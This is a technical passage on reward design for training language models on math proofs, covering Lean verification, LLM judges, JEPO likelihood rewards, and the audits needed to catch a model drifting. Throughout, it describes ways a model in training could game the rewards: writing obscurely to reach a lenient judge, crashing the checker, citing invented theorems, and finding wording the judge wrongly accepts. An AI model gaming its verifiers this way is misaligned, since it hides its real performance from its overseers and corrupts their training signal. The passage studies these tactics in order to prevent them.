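AT EACH TRAINING STEP, for each group of attempts
    if the problem is OUTSIDE:
        if it has a reference solution: train on that solution's likelihood
        else: judge all attempts alike, and reduce the group's weight
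        go to the next group

    translate and check each attempt against the stored statement
    if the infrastructure fails: rerun on a clean server
        if the whole group still fails: leave the group out
        if one attempt still fails: count it as "no verdict"

    verified:           reward 1
    checked and failed: reward 0, with no appeal to the judge
    no verdict:         reward 0, or a capped judge score
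                        if another attempt in the group is verified
```

The test solutions can be reference proofs or the work of a frozen model. Deciding in advance whether a problem goes to the judge stops the model in training from sending it there through its writing style. If the pipeline instead called the judge whenever every attempt in a group got no verdict, a group of eight compressed attempts in the style example would reach the judge 13% of the time ($0.775^8$), and a group of eight explicit ones less than once in a million.

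### What each branch prevents

Rerunning attempts after a server crash keeps the crash from counting against the model. Reruns need a limit, though, because a model could learn to write expressions so large that Lean runs out of memory. If the procedure excluded these attempts from the update, the model could also avoid a bad verdict by crashing the checker. The procedure therefore doesn't exempt an attempt that keeps failing while the others run normally.

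For problems that cannot be formalized, the same judge grades every attempt in the group, so an attempt gains nothing by failing to translate. The judge may still favor confident wording. To limit the damage, the procedure lowers the group's weight after GRPO normalizes the rewards, since normalization would cancel a weight applied earlier. A stricter judge also helps. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if its judge accepts it on all eight readings. However, this can reject many correct proofs. If the readings were independent and the judge accepted 95% of correct proofs on each one, only 66% of correct proofs would pass all eight.

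When a problem can be stated in the formal language, giving zero reward to attempts that receive no verdict removes the model's incentive to write obscurely when it is unsure. Capping the reward for these attempts at a low value preserves most of this effect, but only if another attempt at the same problem is verified. Otherwise, normalizing the rewards cancels the effect.

Barring appeals after a failed check stops persuasive prose from overturning Lean's verdict. In the style example, a judge that accepts 95% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones would approve 36% of the explicit attempts that Lean had rejected, and 77% of those approvals would be mistakes. But the rule also leaves 3% of all explicit attempts wrongly rejected, because they are correct but the translation garbled them.

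### When the diagnosis is wrong

| Actual cause | Diagnosis | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing import or old library version | Attempt has no verdict | Correct work loses reward, possibly across a whole subject |
| Obscure writing | Problem outside formal reach | The model gets access to the judge |
| Garbled translation of a correct proof | Checked and failed | Correct work gets 0 with no appeal |
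| Gap in the proof that the translator filled | Verified | Incomplete work gets full reward |

A wrong diagnosis matters most when the model can cause it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on MATH-500 after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% after training with clean rewards. In another, a model trained on arithmetic tasks with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast supports deciding each problem's status before training, when the model cannot influence any errors.

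If the pipeline translates whole proofs with a translator as weak as the baseline in LeanTutor, most correct proofs could be labeled "checked and failed". That label should require stronger evidence, such as a proof that the claim is false, or a rejected step whose translation has passed a separate check that it preserves the meaning. Any other failure should count as "no verdict".

The opposite error occurs when the translator fills gaps in the written proof. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* tests for this by deleting the justification for one step of a written proof while keeping the step's claim. A judge then determines whether the Lean version leaves the gap open or supplies its own proof of the step. If it supplies one, Lean's acceptance does not show that the written argument was complete.

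Some misdiagnoses cannot be fixed without creating another problem. For example, a correct attempt may rely on a theorem that Mathlib lacks, even though the test solutions translated without it. Exempting such attempts from the zero would protect correct work, but a model could then cite an obscure or invented theorem whenever it was unsure. The capped score is a compromise between penalizing correct work and encouraging such citations.

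### Lean for "true" answers only

Whether a formal system can check a solution can also depend on the answer. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) trained models on logic puzzles that give facts and if-then rules and ask whether a claim is true or false. The reward came from a program that applies the rules to derive every conclusion it can. To test whether Lean could replace this program, they used another program to translate 187 questions into Lean and generate the proofs, then counted how many of the puzzles' labels Lean confirmed.

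| Puzzles | "True" labels confirmed | "False" labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 of 29 | 12 of 32 |
| Redundant rule removed | 42 of 42 | none in sample |
| Essential rule removed | 22 of 22 | 0 of 20 |
| Contradiction added | 12 of 12 | 18 of 30 |
| All | 104 of 105 (99.0%) | 30 of 82 (36.6%) |

The puzzles label a claim false whenever it does not follow from the premises, but showing it is false in Lean requires a proof of its negation. In one puzzle, a rule that young people are nice implies that Anne is nice. Removing that rule changes the label to "false", but the remaining premises don't prove that Anne is not nice. The 18 confirmations on contradictory puzzles are not reassuring either, because in classical logic contradictory premises imply every claim and its negation.

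Bao and colleagues suggest either adding an axiom that makes underivable claims false or using Lean only for "true" verdicts and the original program for "false" ones. In the main text they describe the second option as already in place, but in the appendix they list it as future work. Either way, the figures measure how well Lean can check known labels and do not come from a model trained on Lean's verdicts.

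Dividing the work this way is safe because the original program is exact. If a language-model judge checked the "false" answers instead, the model's answer would determine its grader, which would create an incentive to answer "false" whenever it was unsure. To avoid this, a pipeline should assign the grader based on the question.

The training algorithm also affects how much an unreachable question matters. If all attempts at a question fail alike, GRPO gives each an advantage of 0. Bao and colleagues use REINFORCE, a simpler method, and subtract a running average of rewards across problems. Their proposed Lean reward is −1 for a failed proof step. If the running average were 0.5, each failure on an unreachable question would get an advantage of −1.5, even if the model's answer was correct. In a pilot with eight handwritten examples, a syntax error and a misspelled theorem name earned the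 same −1 as faulty reasoning.

### Learning from a reference solution

Many problems that cannot be formalized come with a written solution. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train on such solutions without a judge, which they consider unreliable on long answers and easy to over-optimize against. Their method, JEPO, rewards reasoning that makes the written solution more probable.

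Let $x$ be the problem, $a^*$ the reference solution, and $c$ the reasoning that the model writes first. The goal is to raise $\log \pi(a^*|x)$, the log-probability of the reference solution averaged over all possible reasoning, which is impractical to compute. JEPO samples $n$ pieces of reasoning and maximizes a lower bound:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a^*|x,c_i)\right] \le \log \pi(a^*|x).$$

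The bound gets tighter as $n$ grows. Before scaling, each piece of reasoning gets the advantage

$$A_i = \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\pi(a^*|x,c_j) - \log \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\pi(a^*|x,c_j),$$

which measures how much including it raises the average. Suppose that four pieces of reasoning give the reference solution probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1:1. Their advantages are then +0.41, 0, −0.15 and −0.15. A supervised term also trains the model to produce the reference solution after the reasoning it sampled.

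The reward never depends on a proof that the model writes, so the model can't earn it by writing obscure or persuasive proofs. However, the reward favors the reference solution's method. If the reference solution maximizes $xy(72-3x-4y)$ using the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, correct reasoning that sets up partial derivatives will probably make the reference solution less likely and get a negative advantage.

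Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on 58,088 written proofs, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At both sizes, JEPO gave held-out reference proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data. Without the supervised term, the 70-billion-parameter model plateaued at a worse level. Nobody graded proofs that the models wrote, so the experiment did not test whether the models' own proofs improved.

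They also tried a form of routing on about 22,000 problems, at least 40% of which had answers that their rule-based checker could not verify. The hybrid used ordinary reinforcement learning if any of four attempts passed the checker and JEPO if none did. On a measure that combined the checker with a judge, JEPO and the hybrid both scored slightly higher than reinforcement learning alone, with most of the gain on problems the checker could not verify. The hybrid does not distinguish an uncheckable answer from four wrong attempts, but this does little harm because a correct reference solution is useful in both cases.

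In a later, less encouraging test, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 50,000 proofs (*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity, JEPO | Perplexity, supervised | Reasoning length before | Reasoning length after JEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
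| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 tokens | 34 tokens |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.78 | 2.77 | 226 tokens | 14 tokens |

The models almost stopped reasoning before the proof, so the method became little more than supervised fine-tuning. Penalizing short reasoning preserved its length but made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues trained about ten times longer, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, so JEPO may need far more compute to beat supervised training. In a mixed pipeline, the models might also start skipping the reasoning on problems that Lean can check, so reasoning length needs monitoring.

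### What to measure during training

A diagnosis that is accurate at the start of training may not stay so. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. They also point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, not from a model in training.

The easiest measure to collect is the share of attempts in each branch, broken down by subject. It should come from a fixed set of problems, because a batch with more geometry will have more failures even if the model's writing has not changed. Rerunning old attempts through the current pipeline helps show whether a change in these shares came from the model or from the translator or library.

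The share of attempts in each branch does not show whether the rewards are right, so experts should grade a random sample from every branch without seeing the branch, the judge's score or the training step. *Beyond Correctness* argues that no automatic test can replace human auditing of translations. With 100 graded attempts, the margin of error on the percentage correct is about 10 percentage points. The sample is more useful for finding how many of the wrong attempts the judge approved, since that number can change much more than the percentage correct.

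Comparing the judge with Lean requires no expert time. The pipeline sends the judge some attempts that Lean has already verified or rejected, and does not use the judge's scores as rewards. The results need correcting for errors in the formal check, which rejects some correct attempts. The comparison also provides little evidence of the judge's accuracy on attempts that fail to translate, which may contain errors that are harder to see.

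A neutral rewrite tests whether style caused a failure. Another model restates the attempt in plain notation, without adding or correcting any mathematics, and the pipeline translates the result. A control group of failed attempts should get the same number of new translations without a rewrite, since retries alone often succeed. The rewriter may also repair the argument, so a step should be deleted from some attempts before they are rewritten. If those also pass, the test is measuring the rewriter's ability to fill gaps.

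The next table shows what an audit would find if a model drifted towards a lenient judge. It uses the two invented styles and a judge whose approval earns full reward. The model is fully explicit at the start, half compressed in the middle and fully compressed at the end, and it gradually finds wording that the judge wrongly accepts.

| Measure | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untranslatable attempts | 17% | 47% | 78% |
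| Judge's approval rate on these | 64% | 70% | 77% |
| Share of these that experts find correct | 53% | 49% | 48% |
| Judge's approval rate on the wrong ones | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Correct attempts overall | 60% | 55% | 50% |

The warning sign is that the judge branch grows and its approval rate rises, but expert-graded correctness does not. Neutral rewrites should also succeed more often, because more of the failures now come from style. Someone watching only the training reward would see steady progress. If the judge branch grew because the model had moved to harder mathematics, rewriting would help less and results on the fixed set of problems would change little.

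Some training reports track parts of this. Chen and colleagues reported the share of inconclusive groups and the accuracy of the majority answer at several checkpoints, and Huang and colleagues plotted GPT-4o's reward beside the training reward. Gupta and Joshi find that studies rarely describe their verifiers in enough detail to reproduce the errors. They recommend reporting coverage, the two error rates, measured on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and a trusted reward alongside the one used for training.

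Measuring only at the start and end of training would miss a fast failure. In one study in the survey, 5 of 10 runs trained against a judge collapsed, mostly by settling into empty answers within about 170 steps. In a run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. An audit every few dozen steps would have caught both failures.

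Once the pattern appears, an occasional trusted reward may not be enough to reverse it. In another of the surveyed experiments, using a trusted checker on every tenth step delayed learning instead of stalling it permanently, but preventing collapse took a trusted check on every second step. Experts can't grade that often, so the practical response is to set the judge's cap to zero on problems that formal tools can handle, pause its use elsewhere, and resume from a checkpoint saved before the drift.
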